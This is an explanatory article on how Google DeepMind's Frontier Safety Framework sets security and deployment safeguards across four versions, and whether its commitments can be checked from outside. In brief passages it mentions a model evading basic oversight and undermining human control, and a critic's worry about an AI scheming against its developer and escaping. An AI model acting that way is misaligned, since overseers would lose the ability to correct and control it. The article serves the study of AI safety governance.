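# How Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework Sets Safeguards: From Listed Mitigation Levels to Case-by-Case Judgment

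## What the framework is and what makes a commitment checkable

The Frontier Safety Framework is a document in which Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, sets out how it will handle AI models that could contribute to severe harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a large cyberattack. "Frontier" refers to the most capable current models. The company published the framework in May 2024 and has revised it three times since.

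Several other AI developers have similar documents. Companies began publishing them voluntarily in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write such a protocol, and four more joined the agreement later. In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies that had published a protocol. Google DeepMind was the third frontier developer to adopt one, according to the independent commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

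Companies write these protocols themselves and can rewrite them, so it can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a company did what it wrote. A commitment is checkable when an outsider can tell from public information whether the company kept it.

### Capability levels and the tests for them

*Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) described the procedure when Google DeepMind announced it. Staff identify abilities that could lead to severe harm, test models periodically for signs of those abilities, and apply a plan of safeguards when a model comes close to having them. The wording has changed considerably since then, but the steps remain in the same order.

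The central term in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026, version 3.1) is the Critical Capability Level (CCL), defined as a level of ability at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set a CCL, staff trace the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm and identify the smallest set of abilities the model would need along the way. Version 3.1 has CCLs for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation of people, and machine learning research and development, where the worry is that a model could speed up AI progress beyond what society can manage.

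A model reaches the CBRN level, for example, if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help, in certain "reference scenarios", to add expected harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. The framework does not list these scenarios, and its glossary has no entry for "severe".

Version 3.1 also introduced a lower threshold, the Tracked Capability Level (TCL), for harm that is significant but not severe. There are two TCLs so far. The first is a milder form of the CBRN level, reached when a model's help to the same kind of people creates a material risk of attacks that fall short of severe harm. The second concerns a model's ability to work out the circumstances in which it is running and get around basic oversight. A model reaches this level when the company cannot rule out that, without further safeguards, the model would significantly undermine human control.

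To find out how close a model is to a CCL, Google DeepMind runs early warning evaluations, which are tests that measure dangerous abilities directly. An alert threshold is a result that warns that the model may reach a CCL before the next assessment. In version 1.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company wanted models to reach the alert threshold while the CCL was still a sixfold increase in "effective compute" or three months of fine-tuning away. (Effective compute is a single measure that combines model size, data, algorithmic progress and computing power. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model.) Version 3.1 no longer gives these figures. Google DeepMind now sets its thresholds "marginally earlier" than the CCLs and may base them on expert assessment as well as test scores.

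When a model reaches an alert threshold, it may not yet have reached the CCL. The company assesses how close the model is to the CCL, with outside experts if it sees a need, and draws up a response plan. Most plans consist mainly of safeguards. But the plan may include moving the alert threshold if the company judges that the risk is still acceptable and the CCL is still distant.

### The two kinds of safeguard

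The company divides safeguards into security mitigations and deployment mitigations.

Security mitigations keep a model's weights from being stolen or altered. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model if they also know its architecture, which the structure of the weights might reveal. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organization RAND, explains why this makes weights a valuable target. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. RAND estimates that running a stolen copy would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). One security mitigation is a software interface that lets employees use the weights but makes them hard to copy.

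Deployment mitigations act on a model in use. They include filters, monitoring, account bans and training the model to refuse requests for weapon-making instructions. In version 3.1, the company also counts measures against a model that acts against its operators' intentions.

Deployment mitigations depend on security because a single breach could undo even excellent work on refusals. Someone who steals the weights can train the refusals out of the model, and the company's filters and account bans do not apply to a copy running on someone else's computers.

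For a model that has reached a CCL, the company also prepares a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that safeguards have reduced the model's severe risks to an acceptable level. The risk that remains once the safeguards are in place is called the residual risk.

### RAND's five security levels

Since 2025 Google DeepMind has expressed its security recommendations on a scale from RAND, which runs from SL1 to SL5 and ranks protection by the strength of the attacker that it should withstand:

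- SL1: amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and more experienced ones who attack at random.
- SL2: professional hackers who make opportunistic attempts with moderate effort.
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, industrial spies, and insiders such as a disgruntled employee.
- SL4: the standard operations of leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies.
- SL5: the top-priority operations of the few most capable states.

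Each level includes all the controls of the levels below it. RAND's model system has two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND counts them among the biggest risks to a system at that level. RAND defines SL1 to SL4 as systems that can "likely thwart" the attacker in question. It worded SL5 more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most such operations, and added that nobody could achieve it in 2024.

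RAND built the scale from interviews with security and AI experts, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state. So when a company names a level, it is fairly easy to know which attacker it has in mind, but much harder to say what would stop that attacker.

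### The four versions

The company has changed its way of setting safeguards with each version:

- Version 1.0, 17 May 2024: Google DeepMind listed numbered levels of security and deployment measures, but left for later the work of assigning them to particular CCLs.
- Version 2.0, 4 February 2025: in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) the company recommended a RAND level for each misuse CCL and replaced the numbered deployment levels with a review process built on safety cases.
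- Version 3.0, 22 September 2025: in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) the company wrote out the conditions on which it accepts a model's risk, among them its own assessment that security is adequate even where it has not applied the recommended level.
- Version 3.1, 17 April 2026: Google DeepMind added TCLs, with safeguards in proportion to the lower risk, and raised its recommendation for the CBRN, cyber and manipulation CCLs to "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers other than states.

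As of 29 July 2026, the latest version on Google DeepMind's own list was 3.1. The company published an announcement with each of versions 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0, but for 3.1 it added a short note to its September 2025 post, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025).

### Four questions for a commitment

An outsider who wants to know whether a company has kept a safeguard commitment can put four questions to it:

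1. Does the company state the trigger, that is, the event that obliges it to act?
2. Does it state the required action?
3. Would outsiders see evidence of the action?
4. How wide are the exceptions?

Suppose the manager of a town swimming pool hangs this notice at the entrance: "We measure the chlorine every hour and post the reading here. If it falls below 1 milligram per liter, we close the pool until it recovers. During swimming races we finish the race first." The trigger is a number, and the action is closing the pool, which anyone can recognize. The evidence is the posted reading, which a swimmer could check with a cheap test kit. The one exception lasts a few minutes, and a swimmer can see when it applies.

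Now suppose a new manager replaces the notice with this one: "If water quality gives cause for concern, we will take appropriate measures, unless we judge the water to be adequate, for example because other pools in the area are no cleaner." The trigger is now the manager's concern, which nobody else can observe. Almost anything could count as an appropriate measure, including a phone call. The manager also stops posting readings. The exception covers any day the manager thinks the water is good enough, and the comparison with other pools means the standard can fall whenever the neighbors' standards do.

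The new manager may be more conscientious than the old one, and the water may be cleaner, but swimmers have no way to know. If forty people got ear infections, they could complain about the water, but they would find it hard to show that the manager had violated the notice.

The old notice has faults too. It does not require anyone to close the pool when the chlorine is fine but there is broken glass on the bottom, whereas a manager free to use judgment would close it at once. The limit of 1 milligram might also be the wrong number. The four questions test whether outsiders can tell that a company kept a promise, not whether the promise was well chosen.

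One poor answer can be enough to make a commitment uncheckable. If the old manager had kept the chlorine limit and the duty to close but locked the readings in a drawer, a swimmer who found the pool open couldn't tell whether the water was fine or the manager was ignoring the rule. Companies have the best excuse for a poor answer to the question about evidence. RAND accepted that AI companies hold security information they cannot responsibly publish, but argued in the same passage that people outside still need a shared understanding of how a company's measures translate into actual security. A pool can address this problem by posting a health inspector's certificate on the door, so that swimmers have to trust the inspector instead of the manager.

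In version 3.1, Google DeepMind makes a modest commitment to review the framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that the framework, or its own adherence to it, has fallen materially short. The yearly review has a clear trigger and no exceptions. The action is also fairly clear, since staff assess whether the framework is still suitable and whether the company has followed it. The commitment is weak on evidence, because the assessment goes to the company's own governance bodies and the company does not undertake to publish it. Outsiders will see the result if the review leads to a new version, as the last three rounds of work did, at intervals of seven to nine months. If the next review leads to no change, the company need not publish anything, and outsiders could not tell whether the review had taken place.

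## What the mitigation levels of May 2024 promised

Version 1.0 of the framework has two tables of mitigations, one with five levels for security (0 to 4) and one with four levels for deployment (0 to 3). In the launch post, Dragan and colleagues explained why the company wanted levels instead of one strict standard for every model. Strong safeguards may slow innovation and keep useful abilities from the public, so the company hoped to match the strength of its safeguards to each CCL.

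### Security levels 0 to 4

As the levels rise, fewer people can copy a model's weights on their own, and the company watches those people more closely. Google DeepMind gave a rough RAND equivalent for every level except the lowest:

- Level 0, status quo: the company uses the controls that are standard in the industry. Employees log in with a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code on their phone. There are basic limits on who can open which files, and a red team (a group that plays the attacker) tests the defenses.
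- Level 1, controlled access, roughly RAND L3: staff keep the lists of who may open which files in good order. Only a limited group can reach the weights of the most valuable models. The company locks down the storage of those weights, including the snapshots it saves during training, and keeps models in development apart from models in use. Each model also has a record of its origin that nobody can forge, which makes it hard to slip in an altered version. For these records the company chose a level of SLSA, a public standard for proving how a piece of software was built.
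- Level 2, lockdown of unilateral access, roughly RAND L3 to L4: unilateral access is access that one person can use without anyone else's approval. The company changes its software so that only the core research team has it, apart from exceptions for "business need".
- Level 3, high-trust developer environments, roughly RAND L4: people who still have unilateral access can use it only from special workstations that resist tampering and keep detailed logs. This makes it harder for a hacker to get at the weights by taking over a researcher's account.
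- Level 4, advanced protection, roughly RAND L5: in general no human can reach the weights, even with a colleague's approval. The most valuable models run on machines reserved for them. Google's own AI chips hide the data from the rest of the machine while they work on it. The company also keeps to a minimum the hardware and software that it has to trust, so that even a well-funded attacker finds few weak points.

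Some plain-text copies of version 1.0 give the equivalent of level 1 as "RAND L3.5". RAND has no such level, and the 5 is a footnote number. The footnote cites RAND's 2023 interim report because the final one was not yet out. If the interim levels meant about the same as the final ones, level 4 corresponds to SL5, which RAND believed nobody could achieve in 2024.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies closely, objected in *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious* (2024) that some employees would keep unilateral access to the model weights until the table's top level. Almost a year earlier, Anthropic had said that it was introducing two-party control, which prevents anyone from reaching the weights alone, though Stein-Perlman added that Anthropic had not announced that the system was in place. He was also surprised to find the status quo at level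 0. Because of Google's reputation for excellent security, he had assumed that it was already at about level 2 or 3.

Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who helped develop the framework, replied under the post. He doubted that Anthropic meant to claim so much for two-party control. He wrote that any company that rents computers from a cloud provider trusts the provider not to look at the model, and that the cryptographic methods that would remove this need for trust are very expensive. On level 0, he said the table left out many of RAND's example measures because Google already had them. He named two from RAND's third level, advanced red-teaming and a program against insider threats, but said he did not know all the details.

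If Shah was right, Google's actual security in May 2024 was better than the words "status quo" and "level 0" suggest. But then the table mostly listed measures Google might add, and an outsider could not use it to work out which attackers Google could already withstand.

### Deployment levels 0 to 3

At deployment level 0, also called the status quo, the company trains its models to behave safely and filters out general misuse.

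At level 1, Google DeepMind aims its safeguards at the specific dangerous ability. For a model that could help an amateur make a known biological weapon, this might mean training the model to refuse such requests, filtering questions and answers about dangerous pathogens, monitoring for suspicious patterns of use, and responding to them under a set procedure. A red team periodically tests the safeguards.

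At level 1, the company would apply safeguards "where appropriate", and it defined them as the full suite of "prevailing industry safeguards". Because of that definition, the standard depends on what other companies do. If all of Google's competitors stopped filtering questions about pathogens, level 1 would become weaker even if Google left the text unchanged.

At Level 3, prevention of access, the company wanted high confidence that nobody could reach the dangerous ability. It admitted that the technical means for this were "currently an open research problem", and paired the level with highly restricted and monitored internal use.

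### The target at deployment level 2

Level 2, "safety case with red team validation", is the most demanding level that anyone knew how to attempt, and it comes closest to a rule that a company could be caught breaking. The purpose is to keep the number of incidents below "a prespecified amount". The company goes through four steps:

1. It writes a safety case that takes account of the dangerous ability and the setting in which people will use the model, and derives a robustness target from it.
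2. It applies much the same safeguards as at level 1.
3. A red team attacks the safeguards before release.
4. The company releases the model only after it has demonstrated that the safeguards meet the target.

Level 2 uses much the same safeguards as level 1, but the company has to set a standard for how well they work and delay the release until tests show that they meet it. At level 1, it can release a model first and test the safeguards afterwards.

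Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model could help amateurs carry out severe cyberattacks. The company expects 10,000 attempts a year to misuse it this way and decides that fewer than ten may succeed, so its safeguards have to stop more than 99.9 percent of attempts. The red team makes 3,000 attempts and fails every time. If the safeguards let through one attempt in a thousand, the chance of 3,000 straight failures would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5 percent. So the company can be fairly confident that it has met the target, provided that the red team is as skilled and varied as the real attackers. If one attempt had succeeded, the company could not claim this confidence and would have to improve the safeguards or test them for longer.

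Prespecifying the target matters because, if the company chose it after seeing the results, it could declare that twenty successful attacks a year had been acceptable all along. If the number is already written down, an employee who knows it can object.

An outsider could not check whether the company had met its target, because version 1.0 does not say that the company would publish it. It also does not specify what counts as an incident, over what period the company would count, or whether the red team would come from outside Google. After a release, outsiders might hear of some attacks in which criminals had used the model, but they would not know how many the company had decided to accept.

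Deployment level 2 also contains the only numbered link between the two tables. Its entry calls for "some protection" against the company's own staff misusing the dangerous ability, such as automated monitoring and logging of large internal uses, and ends with the words "Security Level 2". A company at this level would apparently also have to restrict unilateral access to the weights. Level 3 calls only for "high security", without a number.

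The remark about internal use led to a second exchange. Stein-Perlman complained that the company had not said whether "deployment" includes use by its own staff, which matters if much of the risk comes from a laboratory using its AI to build more AI. Shah answered that the word meant external deployment unless otherwise stated, and pointed to level 2 for internal use. Stein-Perlman replied that this part of level 2 seemed aimed at misuse by employees, while he worried more about an AI that schemes against the company and escapes. Shah agreed that the deployment mitigations covered only misuse. The team had started there because deliberate misuse seemed likely to appear first.

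### No CCL had a level

Version 1.0 has seven CCLs. One concerns autonomy and covers a model that can acquire resources and run more copies of itself on rented hardware. Two concern biological weapons, where a model could significantly help amateurs develop known threats or experts develop new ones. Two concern cyberattacks, where a model could fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organizations or enable an amateur to carry out severe attacks, such as disrupting critical infrastructure. The last two concern machine learning research, which a model could speed up significantly (for instance by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress) or automate entirely.

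Google DeepMind did not assign a mitigation level to any of the critical capability levels (CCLs). It wrote that the security levels "may be applied" to model weights. It called the deployment options "illustrative" and said they would need tailoring to different uses and risks. In the section on future work, it said it would develop plans to map the CCLs to the mitigation levels once it better understood the risks and the settings in which people would use its models.

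The level numbers in the CCLs' names are unrelated to the security level numbers, as Stein-Perlman pointed out. Six of the seven CCLs have "level 1" in their names, so a reader might wrongly assume that a model at "Bio amateur enablement level 1" must have security level 1.

Suppose a town publishes a building code that carefully describes four grades of fire door, from plain wood to insulated steel, but leaves for later the decision about which buildings need which grade. An inspector could use this code to identify the grade of any door in town, but she could not fine the owner of a crowded theater for having plain wooden doors.

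*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2024) defines an if-then commitment as a commitment to put certain safeguards in place if certain situations arise. Version 1.0 lists both the situations and the safeguards, but the company had not yet paired them. This may be why reviewers formed such different impressions of the document. The Carnegie Endowment counted it among three "relatively detailed" frameworks, and in August 2024 METR also listed it as one of three detailed policies. The framework's two lists are fairly detailed, but critics who called it vague were mostly asking what the company would do with a particular model.

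The four questions for a commitment show how much depended on the missing pairing.

The company would act when a model passed a set of early warning evaluations, each with a specific "pass" condition, but it had not published those conditions. It was also only "aiming" to test models at every sixfold increase in effective compute. Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), in *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework*, compared this with fourfold for Anthropic and twofold for OpenAI, and thought that sixfold was "at best pushing it".

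The framework required Google DeepMind to "formulate a response plan", which could have called for security level 4 or for no change at all. The company also said it would put work on hold, or add further protocols, if a model's capabilities outpaced its safeguards. That statement was vague in the same way, because it referred to "appropriate" safeguards.

Stein-Perlman found no mention of publishing evaluation results or announcing that a model had reached a threshold. The company was only "exploring internal policies" for alerting "relevant stakeholder bodies". Outsiders have little other evidence about security. In the talk *Security*, published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and said that none of this is publicly stated.

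The question about exceptions hardly arises, because an exception needs a rule to depart from.

### What the critics wanted and how the company answered

Stein-Perlman published his review the day after the framework came out. He wrote that it "uses the word 'aim' a lot and the word 'commit' never". (Some form of "aim" appears seven times.) He found the company's description of its plans helpful, but did not think the company deserved much credit without commitments.

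More importantly, he argued that the company could not have committed itself to this text even if it had wanted to. It could have promised to run its evaluations on schedule, but not to apply particular safeguards in response to particular results, because the document did not match safeguards to results. He noted that this matching might even come too late to count as an advance commitment, since the company planned to write its response after a model had reached the threshold.

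The gap also made it hard to judge the CCLs. Stein-Perlman thought they were high and that a model at six of the seven would be a very big deal. But he added that nobody can call a threshold too high without knowing which safeguards go with it. A high threshold for adding security could be reasonable at a company that always applies strong security to every model, but it would be reckless at one that takes no precautions until a model reaches the threshold.

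Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, reviewed the framework a month later and agreed that it was weak and unambitious, though he thought any framework was far better than none. He would have accepted security level 2 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, then one of Google's leading models, if Google was also preparing to move up, but he thought it "utterly bonkers" to be at level 0. He thought level 3 was pointless if other laboratories with similar models stayed at 0, presumably because a thief could steal an equally capable model from one of them.

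He also sketched how the levels should rise as models become more dangerous, starting with security level 2 or 3 and deployment level 1. For more dangerous models he wanted security level 4 and no deployment. For the most dangerous he would delete the weights, unless the developer had made the model on purpose and understood it far better than anyone could at the time. He did not know what Google DeepMind would do in each case, and wrote: "We have mitigation levels, but we have no mitigation plans."

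Shah first replied to the complaint about commitments by saying that the company preferred to try out the framework for a while and fix any problems, because the science was at an early stage and best practices would need to evolve. He was glad that Google's leadership took commitments seriously and thought carefully about which ones to make.

In August he gave a fuller answer with two colleagues in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024). They accepted that the framework did not include commitments and again gave the state of the science as the reason. "But ultimately, what we care about is whether the work is actually done," they wrote. They said the company had run and reported dangerous-capability tests for Gemini 1.5, which they believed were sufficient to rule out extreme risk with high confidence. They also described the mapping from CCLs to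 safeguards as "high on our list of priorities".

The argument about work actually done is a good one for testing. Google DeepMind had published its test results for Gemini 1.5 and for Gemma 2, a smaller model that anyone could download, so outsiders could see that it had done the tests, whether or not it had committed to them. The argument is much weaker for safeguards. According to Dragan and colleagues, the models of the day were not capable enough to pose the risks in question, so the company had not yet had to do the work that the critics were asking about. It would have to do that work for some later model, and nobody outside the company could tell what it would involve.

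Google DeepMind's argument that the science was at an early stage explains why it did not want to commit to permanent safeguards. But it expected to revise the framework, so it could have published a provisional mapping from capability levels to mitigation levels and corrected it later. The company based the framework on responsible capability scaling, and it listed preparing mitigation plans in advance among the core components of that approach.

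Shah and colleagues mentioned another difficulty. The framework applies to all of Google, which puts its models into many products, while its competitors might have one chatbot and one interface for programmers, and this affects Google's plans for safeguards. That seems a fair reason for not assigning each CCL a single deployment level, since a filter that suits a public chatbot might be useless or in the way in a tool for a few hundred biologists. But it is a poor reason for leaving out the security levels, because it makes no difference which product stolen weights came from.

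### How much there was to lose

Google DeepMind used version 1.0 for less than nine months. An outsider could not have shown in that time that the company had broken a promise about safeguards, because version 1.0 did not require it to apply safeguards to any model. Later versions therefore had no checkable safeguard commitment to remove.

Version 1.0 contained most of the material for a commitment that could be checked. The company only needed to assign each of its seven critical capability levels (CCLs) a security level and a deployment level from its two tables. For example, it could have written that a model that significantly helps amateurs with biological weapons requires security level 2 and deployment level 2. Outsiders would then have known what the company had promised, although they still could not have checked inside Google whether it had kept the promise. But an employee would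 have known whether colleagues outside the core research team could access the weights alone, and an auditor could have compared the red team's results with the target and the release date. Either could have given a yes or no answer, which is harder when the commitment is to take appropriate measures.

Dropping the numbered levels would lose more for deployment than for security. RAND's scale could replace the security levels, and anyone can look up which attacker a RAND level refers to. Deployment safeguards had no similar public scale, so if the company dropped its own levels, it would also drop the only published rule that required it to name a level before a release and then meet it.

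Version 1.0 did not require any model to have security equivalent to RAND's L3. Its lowest level above the status quo was roughly L3, but a model at one of the CCLs could have stayed at level 0 without contradicting the text. The "Security Level 2+" in version 3.1 therefore doesn't lower an earlier requirement, though it can seem to when readers compare the RAND equivalents.

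## How to check a security commitment

In version 2.0 of the framework, Google DeepMind gave each misuse CCL a recommended RAND security level, which it had put off doing in version 1.0. An outsider who learns that a model has reached one of these CCLs can now look up which attackers its weights should withstand. But the company also dropped its own levels 0 to 4 and the measures it had listed for each, and it did not adopt RAND's measures in their place.

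### RAND's goals without its measures

Each level on RAND's scale has a goal, which is to thwart a certain kind of attacker, and a benchmark, which lists the measures RAND considers the minimum for reaching that goal. The SL2 benchmark, for instance, calls for a developer to keep its weights on servers and never on local devices, log all sensitive interactions with the weights, and bring in outsiders to review its security. Google DeepMind wrote that its framework refers to RAND's principles and not the benchmarks, and it has kept to this in both later versions.

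The company's reason is that AI security is an area of active research, so it expects the measures behind each level to change substantially. It also quoted RAND's caveat that the benchmarks are not a complete standard or a compliance regime, and that they should inform a security team's decisions without overriding them.

RAND did include this caveat, but in the same chapter it warned about the opposite mistake. General security frameworks have moved away from fixed levels and now let each organization define its own requirements. RAND thought this reasonable for a company that mainly risks its own money, but a problem when the company's security affects everyone, because organizations can reach very different ideas of what is enough. It therefore made its scale fairly prescriptive, and suggested using the benchmarks to check whether a company consistently falls short of what experts expect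 at a given level. The caveat is a good reason not to treat the list as a checklist, but a weaker reason for leaving it out, since Google DeepMind could have started from the list and explained any departures.

The argument that the science is changing is also weakest at SL2, which the company recommended most often and on which RAND's experts largely agreed.

An auditor with full access to Google's systems would still find the benchmark easier to check than the goal. She could determine whether any copy of the weights was on a laptop. To check the goal, she would have to judge whether the system could "likely thwart" most opportunistic attacks by professionals, and another competent auditor might disagree with her. Even a successful theft might not show that the goal was missed, because a system that stops most attacks can still fail once.

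Zach Stein-Perlman, who criticized version 1.0, had welcomed its RAND equivalents. In *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious*, he called RAND's forthcoming report "much more exhaustive" than the company's own table. RAND's report was more exhaustive because of its list of measures, which the company then left out.

### The level for each CCL

The recommended levels have changed only once, when the company raised the misuse CCLs in version 3.1. A dash means the version has no such CCL.

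| CCL | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift | SL2 | SL2 | SL2+ |
| Cyber uplift | SL2 | SL2 | SL2+ |
| Cyber autonomy | SL2 | – | – |
| Harmful manipulation | – | SL2 | SL2+ |
| Machine learning research: acceleration | SL3 | SL3 | SL3 |
| Machine learning research: full automation | SL4 | SL4 | SL4 |

("Uplift" is the help that a model gives an attacker beyond what other tools provide.)

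The two research CCLs have higher levels because a thief could use such a model to build still more powerful ones. Google DeepMind said it did not go beyond SL3 for a model that only accelerates research because it expects the acceleration to come from systems of models built into workflows, so the weights alone would be worth less to a thief. If so, some of the value lies in the code and know-how around the weights, which the recommended levels do not cover. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, published in July 2026, has a separate five-level scale for such knowledge. It notes that nobody can lock this knowledge away as a single file, because it is spread over source code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

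While the company was fixing the levels, it loosened some of the triggers. In version 2.0, a model reached the acceleration CCL if AI progress sped up substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 removed the figure and replaced the years with "historical rates". The cyber uplift CCL in version 2.0 required an attacker's costs to fall by a factor of ten or more. Since version 3.0, it has required enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale".

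Google DeepMind recommends no security level for the two TCLs in version 3.1. For the TCL on stealth and situational awareness, the company only has to assess its own security as adequate. For the CBRN TCL, it has the same choice as for a CCL, which is either to reach the recommended level or to have security that it otherwise judges adequate. Because there is no recommended level, only the second option is available.

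### What Security Level 2+ adds

RAND has no level called 2+. For the extra protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers other than states, Google DeepMind wrote that the measures "may include, for example":

- dedicated teams for insider risk
- background checks and identity verification for staff with sensitive access
- a review of training data for signs of tampering
- a rule that untrusted inputs be processed only in sandboxes, which are isolated environments where harmful code can do little damage
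- advanced red-teaming that imitates well-resourced attackers
- an active search for intruders, with staff ready to respond at any hour.

This is more detailed than version 2.0, which gave no examples of measures for any level, and version 3.0, which had only brief footnotes saying that SL2 "may include" such things as physical security and secure storage. But the words "may" and "for example" mean that Google could claim level 2+ without having any particular item on the list.

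The change also covers insiders, whom RAND's SL2 leaves out. The attackers that 2+ should address are nearly the same as those RAND assigned to SL3. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes advanced red-teaming and a program against insider threats.

RAND also considered three measures critical against insiders: fewer people with access to the weights, interfaces that make the weights hard to copy, and several independent layers of defense. None of them is among the examples for 2+. Google DeepMind mentions hardened interfaces as a general security mitigation but doesn't tie them to a level. In its footnote on SL3, it says that this level may add measures to prevent unilateral access, harden infrastructure and stop data from leaving. So the company has moved the goal of its misuse level close to SL3, but it apparently reserves some of the most important measures for the research CCLs. Stein-Perlman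 had argued that limiting the number of people with access matters less than preventing those people from emailing the weights away. By his standard, the most important measures would come only at SL3.

Google may also have met part of level 2+ long before writing it down, if Rohin Shah was right in 2024 that the company already had advanced red-teaming and a program against insider threats.

### SL2 and the old in-house levels

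Version 1.0's first level above the status quo was roughly RAND L3, which is higher than SL2. SL2 could therefore match only level 0, the status quo, for which Google DeepMind gave no RAND equivalent. If it does match, the SL2 recommendation added little to what Google was already doing.

This comparison depends on whether RAND's 2023 interim report, which the company used for version 1.0, numbered the levels the same way as the final report of 2024. RAND revised some details between the two. According to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, the interim report described 40 ways to steal weights, while the final one has 38. The contents of the levels suggest that the numbers roughly match. The company put restrictions on unilateral access at about L3 to L4, and the final report calls for approval by several people at SL3. But the company put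 computing hardware that hides data during use at about L5, and the final report already calls for it at SL4. If every level in the interim report were numbered one higher than its equivalent in the final report, the first in-house step would equal SL2 and the gap would disappear. The numbering is probably the same, but confirming that would require comparing the two RAND reports.

### Who would steal the weights?

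RAND wrote that its security levels do not in themselves imply what security a model requires. Google DeepMind therefore chose SL2 itself, and it is also the main defender of that choice.

The company gave a reason for each CCL. It argued that the people who would gain most from a model with CBRN abilities have low to medium resources, and are unlikely to threaten the weights as seriously as the groups that SL3 is meant to stop. It accepted that well-resourced states might want a model good at cyberattacks, but expected defenders to automate too and society to adapt, so stronger security would probably not justify the harm to innovation. It thought that harm from manipulation would come more slowly and that society could defend itself in other ways.

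RAND found that cost and effort rise significantly with each security level, and that companies have to give up much more productivity and convenience at SL4. For cyberattacks and manipulation, the case for SL2 therefore depends on how fast society could adapt, which nobody can measure in advance.

The argument about CBRN has a clearer weakness, which is that it assumes the thief and the eventual attacker are the same person. A skilled group could steal the weights and post them online, where an amateur with no hacking skills could download them. The weights of Meta's original Llama model leaked in roughly this way in March 2023, according to VentureBeat. Security therefore has to stop the most capable thief who might let the weights spread, however few resources the eventual users have. Google DeepMind mentions leaks as a danger in the same table. It also raised the level to 2+ in version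 3.1, partly because of well-resourced attackers other than states, but it kept its old reasoning about low-resourced actors.

Outside critics wanted more than SL2 well before then. The in-house level 2 that Zvi Mowshowitz had thought acceptable for Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024 was roughly RAND SL3 to SL4. He therefore wanted better protection for a model that had not reached any CCL than the company recommended in 2025 for one that could help cause a mass-casualty event. Sella Nevo, a co-author of the RAND reports, told VentureBeat that he was not worried about the models of 2023 but thought that, even on a conservative forecast, the industry was not on track to protect its weights from the attackers who would want them in a few years.

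### When the company may apply less

Google DeepMind describes its security levels as the minimum that the frontier AI field as a whole should apply. Its requirements for itself are in the conditions for accepting a model's risk, which it wrote out in version 3.0. A model that has reached a Critical Capability Level (CCL) meets the security condition if its weights have the recommended level of protection, or if the company "otherwise" assesses its security as adequate. This condition applies during further development as well as at release, so it should also protect a model that has not left the laboratory.

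One of the company's examples of grounds for the "otherwise" judgment, which it added in version 3.1, is "mitigations already in place". This may refer to older measures that work well, but an outsider couldn't distinguish that case from one where the company looked at its existing security and decided not to change it.

Google may also consider its security adequate if it matches or exceeds the security of other models with similar capabilities or risk profiles. Suppose that Google and a rival each have a model at the CBRN CCL and protect it only at SL1. Google could call its security adequate because the rival's is no better, and the rival could do the same if its framework had the same clause. Neither company would have broken its commitment, and outsiders couldn't check the comparison because neither publishes its security level.

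Version 2.0 had a narrower form of this exception, which let the company adjust a level if the model was not meaningfully more capable than other widely available models that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". Outsiders could look for reports of such harm. In version 3.0 the company instead considers whether similar public models have weaker security. Weaker security at a rival now counts as a reason to adjust a level, even if it has led to harm.

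If a thief can get an equally capable model elsewhere, stronger security at Google protects the public less. This makes the idea behind parity sensible, but it does not show that the remaining risk is acceptable, which is what the clause lets the company conclude.

The last ground for an exception is that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. RAND agrees that there is no point in guarding copies of a model that anyone can download. Researchers at Stanford and Princeton quoted by VentureBeat argued that open models reduce market concentration and make AI more transparent, and that evidence of the extra risk was still limited. This exception is the easiest for outsiders to observe because the weights are online, though the weighing of benefits and risks may remain private.

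The company tightened the conditions in one respect in version 3.1. In version 3.0 it introduced the whole list with "if, for example", so a model's risk could be acceptable on grounds the text did not mention. It deleted "for example" there in version 3.1, but the grounds for judging security adequate are still only examples.

### Does security work only if everyone has it?

In version 2.0, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the framework "may depend" on whether other organizations adopted similar protocols, which made every commitment conditional. If someone had shown that Google was not following its framework, the company could have replied that its rivals had no similar protocols.

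The company dropped this sentence in version 3.0 but kept the underlying claim that the recommended levels are effective only if the entire field applies them, and are otherwise of "limited social utility". In all three versions, it also stresses that the field as a whole must take on SL4. Since version 3.0, field-wide adoption has been part of the company's opinion about what works, and no longer a general condition on what it will do. The parity clause, also new in version 3.0, keeps part of that condition for security.

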